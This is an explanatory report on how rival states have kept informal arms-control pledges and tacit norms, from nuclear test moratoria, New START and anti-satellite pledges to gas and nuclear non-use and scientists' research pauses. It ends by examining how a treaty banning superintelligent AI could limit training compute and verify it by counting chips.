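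The United States is moving away from its own pledge too. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) describes a sea-launched nuclear cruise missile due in the early 2030s. Bush had taken the previous one off American vessels. Neither government has formally ended the 1991 commitments, but after 35 years nobody outside Russia can say exactly how far Russia kept them.

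### Nuclear testing since the 1990s

The Soviet Union last tested a nuclear weapon in October 1990, and Gorbachev declared a one-year moratorium in October 1991. The United States last tested in September 1992, and Congress then imposed a nine-month pause that President Clinton kept extending. France and China kept testing until 1996, the year the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature. The treaty is still not in force, yet only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested since.

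The United States has given up relatively little by not testing, because it had already carried out more than 1,000 tests and now maintains its warheads with computer simulations and laboratory experiments. China, with only 45 known tests, probably gives up more. Specialists cited in *Experts* (Losey 2025) think that if Washington resumed testing, other countries would follow and catch up on nuclear knowledge.

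The treaty's monitoring network has operated since the 1990s, although the treaty has not taken effect. According to Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026), Robert Floyd, the network's head, says it can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, compared with about 15,000 tonnes for the Hiroshima bomb.

The disputes concern smaller tests. In February 2026 American officials accused China of conducting a secret test in June 2020 and disguising it by decoupling, the technique that worried their predecessors in 1959. Floyd confirmed that the network had recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. They were far too small for its data alone to establish a cause, and the treaty's on-site inspections cannot begin until it enters into force. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick,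 2026) describes an American experiment meant to make such tests easier to detect.

Political support for the moratorium has weakened since 2023. That November, Putin signed a law withdrawing Russia's ratification of the test ban treaty, which put Russia in the same position as the United States, a signatory that has not ratified. Russian officials said Russia would still not test unless the United States did.

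At the end of October 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would resume nuclear testing (*Is Nuclear Testing Needed?*, The Foreign Service Journal, 2026). It was unclear what he meant. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that he gave the order to the Department of War, although the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads. The admiral he had nominated to command American nuclear forces told senators that Trump probably did not mean explosive tests. Russia's defence minister still called for immediate preparations for full-scale tests. A year earlier, the head of the Russian test site had described it as "fully ready".

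Putin repeated the conditional pledge on 5 November 2025, saying that Russia did not plan to depart from its commitments under the treaty but would respond if the United States or another party tested (Zakharova 2026, *Захарова выразила тревогу из-за подготовки США к ядерным испытаниям*, Vesti). In September 2026 the Russian foreign ministry called Trump's order a direct threat to the moratorium, but said that Russia still observed the moratorium the Soviet Union had begun (*МИД*, AiF, 2026). Apart from the alleged very small tests, the United States, Russia and China had by then gone 30 years or more without a nuclear test.

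### New START from suspension to expiry

New START, which Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* lists its central limits: 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers, deployed or not. The launcher limit made it harder to keep spares ready for a breakout. Before Russia suspended its participation, the two countries carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,017 notifications about their forces, according to Kristensen and colleagues.

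Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, saying Russia could not admit American inspectors while the United States and its allies openly wanted it to lose in Ukraine, but he promised to respect the treaty's limits (Associated Press, 2026). The following month, Isachenkov (2023) reported in *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills* that Moscow had also stopped sharing data on its nuclear forces. The United States withheld its own data in return, calling this a countermeasure.

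For its last three years, the treaty therefore worked much like a political commitment. It was still in force, but both governments kept to its numerical limits by choice and monitored each other from a distance.

Russia's last declaration, for September 2022, listed 1,549 warheads on 540 launchers, one warhead below the limit. The last American declaration, for March 2023, listed 1,419 warheads on 662 launchers. In January 2025 the State Department reported with high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024, but thought it might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, treats this as evidence of how capable intelligence can be without inspectors. Without inspectors, though, the State Department could not tell whether Russia had broken the limit.

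On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States "acts in a similar spirit". He did not require an agreement, or even an American announcement (Liang 2025, *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*). Putin reserved the right to stop if the United States upset the balance, for instance by preparing to put missile interceptors in space. Trump told a reporter that the offer sounded like a good idea, but never formally replied.

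New START expired on 5 February 2026, and Trump called that day for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead. His officials wanted one that also covered Russia's tactical and novel weapons and China's growing arsenal (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw then said the United States had rejected the Russian offer. China had urged Washington to accept it, but refused to join nuclear disarmament talks for the time being.

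The United States and Russia may briefly have had an informal understanding. Axios reported that their negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed keeping the limits for six months. Putin's spokesman confirmed that they had talked about arms control, but said it was hard to imagine an informal extension. Asked about such a deal on 17 February, Yeaw said, "I know of no such agreement."

On 11 February Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would still respect the limits as long as the United States did not exceed them. He added that he had reason to believe Washington was in no hurry to exceed them. The United States has made no matching promise.

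### Both arsenals since the treaty expired

Neither government has published figures for its deployed forces since the treaty expired, so outsiders depend on estimates. Kristensen and colleagues estimated in March 2026 that Russia had about 1,796 strategic warheads deployed, and thought it appeared to remain within the treaty's limits. Their total includes about 200 weapons at bomber bases that the treaty did not count. But they assign almost 1,600 warheads to missiles, slightly above the limit of 1,550, so the estimate is too rough to show whether Russia is keeping its pledge. They assign about 1,370 warheads to American missiles, well below the limit.

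Both countries have spare warheads and could load them onto existing missiles and bombers. The Federation of American Scientists gives these estimates:

| Weapons | United States could add | Russia could add | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 warheads | About 400 | Several years |
| Submarine missiles | 400 to 500 realistically | 200 to 300 | Many months |
| Bombers | Hundreds | Hundreds | Days or weeks |

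The United States has prepared to deploy more nuclear weapons but has not announced that it will. TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* reports that the Air Force is ready to add warheads to its land-based missiles and restore nuclear weapons to the 30 B-52 bombers that cannot now carry them. Minuteman III missiles in service carry one warhead each, but the Air Force tested one with two in March 2026, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Nuclear Weapons Issues & The Accelerating Arms Race* (2026). Congress had already provided $62 million towards reopening submarine launch tubes that the Navy had disabled to comply with New START.

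Russia could not easily see whether such preparations had gone further. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) predicted that American submarines might go to sea with more warheads on their missiles without Russia knowing. They also noted that Putin had offered to keep the treaty's numerical limits without its definitions, so each government can decide for itself what counts. SALT II had no legal force either, but it gave both sides a common way of counting that they continued to use.

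In November 2026, Russia's allies still regretted that nobody had taken up its offer to keep the status quo of New START, according to *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

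Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, suggests that the leaders of the United States, Russia and China could each promise to stay at or below 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, as all three countries already do. Lewis counts 659 for the United States and 540 for Russia in 2022, and about 492 for China, or 642 if it filled all its silos. The countries could count each other's launchers by satellite, so none would have to admit inspectors. Lewis concedes that this would not limit warheads and would mainly buy time for talks. Lewis also recalls that in late 2009, as the START treaty neared its end, Washington suggested a brief political promise to stay within the old ceilings. Russia refused, in part because it could not admit foreign inspectors without a ratified treaty.

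### Pledges not to destroy satellites

A missile that hits a satellite leaves debris that can damage other spacecraft for years. China destroyed one of its own satellites in 2007, creating more than 3,000 pieces large enough to track. In November 2021 a Russian test produced about 1,500, and the crew of the International Space Station, which included Russians, had to shelter in their capsules.

In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground, sea or air. More than 35 other governments have since made the same promise. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 for a resolution calling on all states to do so. Russia and China voted against it and India abstained, so three of the four countries that had carried out such tests did not support the resolution.

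A breach would be obvious because radars track the debris. The United States also gave up little by making the promise. It destroyed a satellite in 2008 with a missile designed for missile defence, and it can keep practising with that kind of weapon against other targets. The pledge also does not cover other ways of attacking satellites. American officials say Russia is developing a nuclear weapon to put in orbit, and placing it there would violate the 1967 Outer Space Treaty.

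No country destroyed a satellite with a missile in the three years after the American pledge. This is weak evidence that the pledge restrained anyone, because such tests were already rare, with four between 2007 and 2021.

In an earlier case, restraint depended more directly on what a rival did. The Soviet Union promised in 1983 not to be the first to put anti-satellite weapons into space, and stopped testing them. The United States destroyed one of its own satellites in a test in 1985. Congress then prohibited further tests against objects in space as long as the Soviet Union conducted none. The Air Force cancelled the weapon in 1988.

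### Conditions that recur

| Pledge | Could a rival see a breach? | Military value given up | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium from 1958 | Yes, except small underground tests | High | 34 months |
| SALT II limits | Mostly | Low to moderate | 7 years |
| Tactical withdrawals | Hardly | Low | Never formally ended, partly broken by American accounts |
| Test moratoria since the 1990s | Yes, above about 500 tonnes | Low for the United States, higher for China | 30 years so far |
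| New START limits after expiry | Launchers yes, warheads barely | Low | 10 months so far |
| Anti-satellite test pledges | Yes | Low | Since 2022, without Russia, China or India |

The low military value of what was given up seems to best explain why some of these pledges lasted. In 1958 the nuclear powers were still learning to make smaller and more powerful warheads, so a pause in testing meant giving up a great deal, and that pledge was the first to break down. By the 1990s the United States and Russia had learned most of what they could from tests. Downs and colleagues would expect this pattern, since governments most readily promise what they would have done anyway. The pledges still had some effect, since without SALT II Reagan would have had less reason to scrap a submarine in 1985.

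Being able to see whether a government is keeping its pledge matters most when that government has a reason to cheat. Nobody could verify the withdrawals of tactical nuclear weapons, but at first both sides were glad to be rid of them. When Russia came to value such weapons more, its rivals could not establish how many it had kept. Judging compliance also requires agreed definitions, which a pledge can borrow from an unratified or expired treaty, as the SALT II and early New START pledges did. Borrowed definitions become less useful as new weapons appear that the old text does not describe.

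Rivals can make these promises because they are easy to reverse. Bush could take his bombers off alert in 1991 because their weapons went into storage, where crews could reload them within days or weeks. A leader who can undo a concession quickly doesn't need to trust the other side much. The threat to undo it also gives the rival a reason to comply, provided both can move at about the same speed. In 1961 the two sides could not, and the Soviet Union gained several months.

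A pledge not to develop superintelligent AI would resemble the 1958 moratorium more than the longer-lasting pledges. Governments that expect AI to decide military contests would be giving up something valuable, and a rival that prepared in secret might gain a lead that others could not close in a few months.

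## Norms that were never negotiated

In 1991 Bush and Gorbachev told each other which weapons they were giving up, but enemies have sometimes kept to a limit that neither side had proposed. The armies that fought over Europe in the Second World War had large stocks of poison gas and almost never used it in battle, and no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since the bombing of Nagasaki. Scientists have also held off on certain experiments before any government forbade them, which is closer to a ban on developing a technology than not using an existing weapon is.

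### How enemies agree without talking

The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) tested how people coordinate when they cannot communicate. In one puzzle, two players had to divide $100 by writing down their claims separately, and got nothing if the claims came to more than $100. Thirty-six of 40 players asked for exactly $50. In another, two commanders each had to choose a front line on a map without consulting the other. Both wanted as much territory as possible but also wanted to avoid a battle. About three in five drew the line along the river. The rest chose such different lines that only one of the 56 possible pairings among them would have worked.

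Schelling called a solution that stands out in this way a focal point. A focal point need not be fair. A commander with the worse side of the river accepts the river as the line because he cannot think of another that his rival would also choose. For the same reason, Schelling thought tacit agreements need terms that differ in kind from the alternatives and not just in degree. "No gas" is clear to everyone, whereas "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom.

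Several limits in the Korean War were never negotiated. Schelling recalled in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), that the United States did not bomb airbases in China, and that Chinese pilots flying from Manchuria touched down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets. The United States also did not use atomic bombs. Schelling doubted that the two sides could have settled on a limit to the size or targets of atomic bombs, because no such limit was obvious enough.

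A focal point gives enemies a place where they could stop, but they must also want to stop. The gas case shows how hard it is to explain why they did.

### Gas in the Second World War

The 1925 Geneva Protocol forbade the use of gas in war, and the main European powers had all ratified it by 1939. Italy nevertheless used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan, which had signed but not ratified, used it in China. Germany murdered millions of Jews with gas in its death camps. Yet apart from isolated incidents, neither side used gas in the fighting in Europe during the Second World War.

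Legal force explains little of this. In a passage reproduced in Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, Schelling argued that the protocol only gave both sides an agreement they could keep if they chose to. Germany had also accepted a 1936 protocol that required submarines to get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. The German navy abandoned that rule early in the war, and American submarines later ignored it in the Pacific.

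Fear of retaliation explains more of why Britain and Germany did not use gas against each other in the Second World War. In 1942 Churchill publicly threatened to use gas on Germany if Germany used it against the Soviet Union. Germany had tabun, a nerve agent that the Allies lacked, but Hitler's advisers told him that the Allies probably had it too. In July 1944, with German flying bombs falling on London, Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider a gas attack and dismissed moral objections as absurd. They advised against it, partly because Germany would reply in kind. But fear of retaliation did not stop the two countries from bombing each other's cities.

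Military habit may account for the difference. The German navy had built its plans around submarines and the British air force around bombing, so their commanders pressed for looser rules. Most army officers disliked gas, which slowed an advance and forced their own men into masks. This also helps explain why accidents did not set off a gas war. In September 1939 a Polish mustard-gas mine killed and injured German soldiers. In December 1943 German bombers sank an American ship at Bari in Italy that was secretly carrying mustard gas, and the gas killed more than 80 people.

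Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, argue that both explanations, lack of preparation and fear of retaliation, depend on a norm. Armies were unprepared for gas partly because moral and legal opposition had kept it from becoming a standard weapon. And governments would not have feared retaliation with gas more than fire-bombing unless they already thought of gas as a different kind of weapon. As evidence, Price and Tannenwald note that the United States did not use gas against Japanese soldiers dug into caves on Pacific islands, where it would have been very effective and Japan could not have retaliated in kind.

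The Pacific case is less clear than this suggests, because until May 1945 Germany could still have retaliated with gas in Europe. After that, American planners studied using gas in the invasion of Japan, but the war ended before anyone had to decide. The norm also did little to protect people who could not retaliate, such as the Ethiopians and the Chinese, and later the Kurds of Iraq. In Europe, fear of retaliation probably accounts for most of the restraint, while the norm gave both sides a limit that neither had to explain.

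### Nuclear weapons since 1945

Fear of retaliation does not explain why nuclear weapons went unused in the early years, though it is an even more natural explanation for their non-use overall. Price and Tannenwald point out that the United States used no nuclear weapons in the crises over Berlin, Korea, the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam and the islands off the Chinese coast, although it had a virtual monopoly on them. It also effectively ruled them out against Iraq in 1991. Schelling adds that the Soviet Union accepted a humiliating defeat in Afghanistan without, as far as he knew, any public discussion of using nuclear weapons.

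Some doubt that a norm prevented nuclear use, arguing that American vital interests were never at stake in these crises. Price and Tannenwald accept that other factors mattered too, including a shortage of bombs, doubts about their usefulness, and luck. But they observe that American leaders in the 1950s considered nuclear strikes over fairly small stakes, whereas most people now assume that only the direst emergency could justify one. The weapons became more plentiful and accurate in the meantime, so military usefulness cannot explain the change.

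The best evidence that the norm restrained governments comes from John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, who wanted to be rid of it. In October 1953 he told colleagues that "somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo". A few weeks later Eisenhower approved a policy of treating nuclear weapons as no less available than other munitions. Schelling thinks such statements were closer to wishes than to decisions, and that "tacit conventions are sometimes harder to destroy than explicit ones" because they exist in people's minds. In 1964 President Johnson treated the record of nonuse as something a leader could throw away, saying that no nation had used the atom against another for 19 years and that to do so now would be a political decision of the highest order.

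By then engineers could make nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional bombs, so the size of the explosion no longer explained the distinction between them. Opponents of the neutron bomb, a small nuclear weapon meant to kill with radiation while doing less damage to buildings, feared that using it might seem acceptable. Schelling also recalls specialists dismissing, without argument, a plan to generate electricity by setting off tiny nuclear explosions underground.

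### What the public would accept

Survey experiments have found that many ordinary people would consider breaking the norm, which suggests that it is not a true taboo. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a bomb in a laboratory in Syria. About 19 percent preferred a nuclear strike to a conventional one when both were equally likely to succeed, and about 51 percent did when the conventional strike was only half as likely to succeed.

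Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) recreated Truman's choice for survey respondents. In the scenario, Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier, the United States invades, and the war reaches a stalemate. Respondents could either continue the invasion, losing 20,000 more American troops, or bomb the city of Mashhad to force a surrender. According to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* (2017), 67 percent supported a conventional bombing that killed 100,000 civilians, and 55.6 percent supported a nuclear strike that killed as many. Just over 59 percent would have backed a president who ordered a nuclear strike, whatever their own preference. Respondents may have felt trapped between two bad choices. When the researchers offered a negotiated peace as a third option, 41 percent chose it, according to the online magazine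 War on the Rocks.

In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), Slovic, Peterson and colleagues reran the Iran scenario with 2,957 Americans and varied the number of soldiers the strike would save.

| Study | American troops saved | Iranian civilians killed | Preferred the nuclear strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagan and Valentino | 20,000 | 100,000 | 55.6% |
| Sagan and Valentino | 20,000 | 2 million | 47.7% |
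| Slovic and colleagues | Not stated | 100,000 | 13.8% |
| Slovic and colleagues | Not stated | 2 million | 14.8% |
| Slovic and colleagues | 40,000 | 100,000 | 50% |
| Slovic and colleagues | 40,000 | 2 million | 35.9% |

More than a fifth of respondents chose a nuclear strike even to save 100 soldiers. Support was lower than in 2017, but the two surveys recruited people differently, so opinion may not have changed. Slovic and colleagues later offered both strikes to everyone. Overall support for using a nuclear weapon rose among people who had at first seen only the strike that killed 2 million, because killing 100,000 looked mild by comparison. These respondents were judging by degree, which Schelling thought would wear a limit away.

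Schwartz (2024) tested whether people condemn other countries for nuclear strikes that they would accept from their own. He reran the terrorist scenario with France, Russia or Pakistan as the attacker, and the Iran scenario with Israel. Americans judged strikes by Russia and Pakistan more harshly than American ones, but not strikes by France or Israel. He reports in Lawfare that support for strikes by foreign countries ranged from 37 to 54 percent in surveys in the United States and India. None of the targets had nuclear weapons. In studies that Schwartz reviews, majorities of Americans and South Koreans opposed using nuclear weapons first against Russia or North Korea, which could strike back.

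Survey respondents spend a few minutes on an invented war and bear no responsibility for it, while leaders have to think about what allies and enemies would do next. The convention that Schelling described requires each government to expect that once somebody crosses the line, others will stop treating it as a line, but it does not require leaders or voters to feel horror at nuclear weapons. Public approval of the bombing of Hiroshima was 85 percent in 1945, whereas 35 percent called the bombings justified in a survey by the Pew Research Center (2025). The experiments suggest, however, that this judgement about the past would not be much of a barrier in a new war.

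### The pause on recombinant DNA

The gas and nuclear norms forbid use, and governments that followed these norms went on building the weapons. Biologists have tried to intervene earlier, at the stage of experiments. In July 1974 eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. One kind would have given bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would have put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into bacteria.

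Nobody is known to have broken the pause. It lasted until about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced it with graded precautions. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The scientists ruled out a few experiments.

The pause required little sacrifice because it lasted seven months, few laboratories could do the work, and the biotechnology industry barely existed. The people who proposed it were among those who had to stop work. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the Asilomar recommendations into conditions for its grants. Congress debated a law but never passed one, so private companies followed the rules voluntarily. The NIH enforced its grant conditions after Martin Cline, a doctor in Los Angeles, treated two patients in Israel and Italy with recombinant DNA in 1980 without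 his university's approval. He lost some of his federal funding. By then the NIH was relaxing its rules because the feared accidents had not happened.

### Editing human embryos

When a doctor edits the genes of an embryo and starts a pregnancy with it, the child can pass the changes on to later generations. The organisers of an international summit in Washington declared in December 2015 that it would be irresponsible to proceed until researchers had settled the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society. In 2017 a committee of the American national academies concluded that such editing might be acceptable for serious diseases under strict conditions. In Schelling's terms, the rule was shifting from "no gas" towards "some gas".

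In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. The editing did not meet the 2017 conditions, since there are safer ways to prevent infection. Several American scientists had known of the plan and some had tried to talk him out of it, but none had made it public. Chinese guidelines already prohibited what he did but set no specific penalties. A court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and in 2021 China made implanting an edited embryo a crime punishable by up to seven years.

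The norm became stricter after the breach. In 2019 Berg and 17 other scientists and ethicists called on governments to declare a moratorium. That year the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos to prevent deafness, but he did not go ahead after Russia's health ministry called it premature. In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues counted 75 countries that prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions, and none that expressly allowed it.

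American law is weaker. Since 2015 Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of such pregnancies, through a clause it must renew every year. Privately funded laboratories may still edit embryos that they do not implant, and investors began funding this work in 2025. Preventive, a San Francisco company, raised about $30 million from backers including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Another start-up, Manhattan Genomics, set out to correct disease genes in embryos. Both companies said they would establish safety first, and neither had announced a pregnancy by the end of 2025. In May 2025 professional societies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium.

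The companies can weaken the norm without defying it. They can develop the technique legally, say it has become safe, and then look for one country that will permit its use. The scientists in 1974 could settle the matter among themselves because no investors were waiting for a return.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Most of the important molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life on Earth uses only one form of each. Chemists can already make some of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against building a whole bacterium out of them. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror-image bacterium, and the viruses that attack ordinary bacteria could not infect it. The scientists thought such a bacterium was at least ten years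 away. They asked researchers not to try to make one, and funders not to pay for such work, unless strong evidence showed it would be safe.

One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up. The request is easier to accept than a ban on embryo editing, because few people stand to gain from the finished organism. Drug developers do want individual mirror-image molecules, which the body breaks down more slowly. Creating a living mirror bacterium is a clear place to draw the line, but many useful steps come before it. Researchers have therefore debated whether to stop earlier, for instance before making a mirror-image ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins.

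### Why secret development is harder to restrain

A nuclear explosion or a gas attack on an army is hard to hide, so the other side can respond. Embryo editing is easier to hide because an edited child looks like any other. The world learned about the twins because He Jiankui had recorded his trial in a public registry and wanted credit for it. Norms among scientists rely heavily on this wish for recognition. Journals can refuse a paper, funders can withdraw a grant, and colleagues can stop cooperating. These sanctions matter less to the staff of a government laboratory, which can reward them with money and honours in secret.

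Soviet scientists attended the Asilomar conference while their government was expanding its secret biological weapons programme. Its researchers later produced strains of plague and anthrax that resisted several antibiotics. New antibiotic resistance was one of the dangers that had led Berg's group to ask for a pause.

Restraint can also look like secrecy. In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission so that Germany could not use their results. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused and published. American physicists did begin withholding papers in 1940, and in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals no longer carried articles on fission. He correctly concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a programme. But the journals would have looked the same if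 the Americans had stopped researching fission.

A norm against superintelligent AI would also have no record of restraint to build on, since several leading companies say openly that they are trying to create it. They could reach it through a series of ordinary improvements, without taking any single step that everybody would recognise as the forbidden one. Governments could perhaps still draw an artificial line. In another of Schelling's puzzles, one player had lost $16, the other had found it, and they had no obvious way to divide it. A mediator suggested $11 for the owner and $5 for the finder, and all 15 players wrote down that split. A published limit on AI training could give governments a place to stop if they want to, but they would still need a way to detect a laboratory that secretly exceeded it.

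## What a ban on superintelligent AI would have to control

Nobody has built a superintelligent AI, so the negotiators of a ban would have to choose a point short of superintelligence at which companies must stop, and nobody knows how far short is safe. The negotiators of the 1963 nuclear test ban, by contrast, knew exactly what they were prohibiting because their governments had already set off hundreds of nuclear explosions.

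### Why the target is hard to define

Developers create an AI model by training it. Computers process huge amounts of data and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it performs well. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a question, is called inference. Developers test a model after training to learn what it can do, because nobody can reliably predict this beforehand. A rule against models that prove to be superintelligent would therefore apply only after somebody had built one.

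*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to solve this problem. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Their draft agreement has fifteen articles and defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that ability, so the draft legally presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits on AI development without permission is trying to build superintelligence, whatever they say they intended. This presumption covers companies that might reach superintelligence through a series of ordinary improvements.

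The chips that train the most advanced AI models also run chatbots and train software for self-driving cars, and the same researchers can work on any of these. A government that gave up nuclear weapons could close its bomb laboratories and keep its power stations, but dangerous and ordinary AI work are often done in the same building.

Private companies lead the field, so a government would have to restrain its own industry before it could promise anything to a rival. Several heads of these companies have called superintelligence a threat to humanity but kept working towards it. Scher and colleagues note that one of them, Elon Musk, has indicated that he takes part because it would happen without him. Countries face the same difficulty. In 2025 the group estimated that an American halt would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint halt by the two countries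 would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) still put China only slightly behind in September 2026.

### The limits on training

The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform. The number used to train a model is a rough guide to how capable it will be.

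| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors must approve it in advance, and it may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

The upper limit is well below the amount of computation companies already use to train models. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, about 30 had passed 10²⁵, the first of them OpenAI's GPT-4. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows where the danger begins, and they point out that the Washington Naval Treaty also made governments scrap ships they already had. People could keep using existing models, many of which anyone can download. The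 separate limit on further training is meant to stop developers from making those models much stronger.

For a run in the middle band, the developer would hand over its code, its training data and an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing, so an official from either country could block a product from the other's companies. The inspectors could examine the data but not take it away. An international technical body could halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities, and could allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine. Worries about companies' secrets helped to defeat the inspection protocol for biological weapons, which would have intruded much less.

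An Executive Council would run the agreement. At first its only members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same FLOP limits but a fifteen-member council that decides most questions by majority. A two-member council would be quicker to set up and reflects which countries lead in AI. It would also let either government keep a control list unchanged while the technology advances, as Russia has done in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

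### Counting chips

A limit on calculations does little if other governments cannot find the computers that perform them. Scher and colleagues therefore base their ban on controlling AI chips, which are expensive, specialised and much easier to count than software. They measure computing power in H100s, a chip made by the American company Nvidia. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a facility that its government had declared and opened to inspection.

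Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would update the register every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, but moving them would require 14 days' notice and approval. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors saw it destroyed, since a workshop might otherwise repair and resell it.

New chips would be easier to follow because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, using lithography machines that only ASML makes and whose export the Netherlands already controls. Under the draft, monitors would track each AI chip from the factory to a declared facility, and a factory that did not admit them would have to stop making AI chips. Members could buy chips from one another fairly freely, but they would need the consent of both the United States and China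 to buy chipmaking machines, because a state might join, build factories and then leave. Taiwan probably could not sign, but it already accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. The weak point is China's chip industry, which is growing and depends less on foreign suppliers each year.

### What inspectors could find today

Scher and colleagues estimate how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the forbidden level of training, and how easily other governments could find them. Their estimate of how easily clusters could be found is a judgement, since nobody has tried this kind of search.

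| Chips (in H100s) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Chance of finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Very good |
| 10,000 | About 1 day | Probably good |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | Poorer, and worse below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | Poor |

Satellites can see the buildings, transmission lines and waste heat of the largest sites. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, while 1,000 need under one megawatt and could fit in an ordinary industrial building. For clusters this small, inspectors would depend on sales records, interviews with technicians and whistleblowers, to whom the draft offers asylum.

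A cluster of 1,000 chips would cost about $30 million. If it ran undetected for a year, it could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is thirty times the limit and enough to train a model on the scale of GPT-4. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by 2025, and even the lower figure would be enough for a hundred such clusters. No single cluster could come close to the largest training runs of the leading companies. A hidden project of this size would therefore be unlikely to produce superintelligence with present methods, but that could change if the methods improve.

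Inspectors would also have to check what the declared chips were doing. They could ask the operator for a record of its computations, rerun a sample and compare the results. They could monitor a site's power use and network traffic. They could also require slow cables between chips, because training with 2025 methods needs far faster connections than inference does. A cluster wired this way could serve customers but could not train a large model. If inspectors could not verify a site in any of these ways, the operator would have to switch off its chips.

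Today's chips have no built-in monitoring that a suspicious foreign government could rely on. Scher and colleagues accept an earlier estimate that chips with secure monitoring would take two to five years to develop, and they want continuous on-site inspections until then. Baker, Kulp and colleagues reached a similar view in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They describe six largely independent ways to check compliance, which use features of the chips, devices attached to them, or people such as whistleblowers. They conclude that states could eventually combine these methods, but that engineers have yet to build or seriously test much of the technology.

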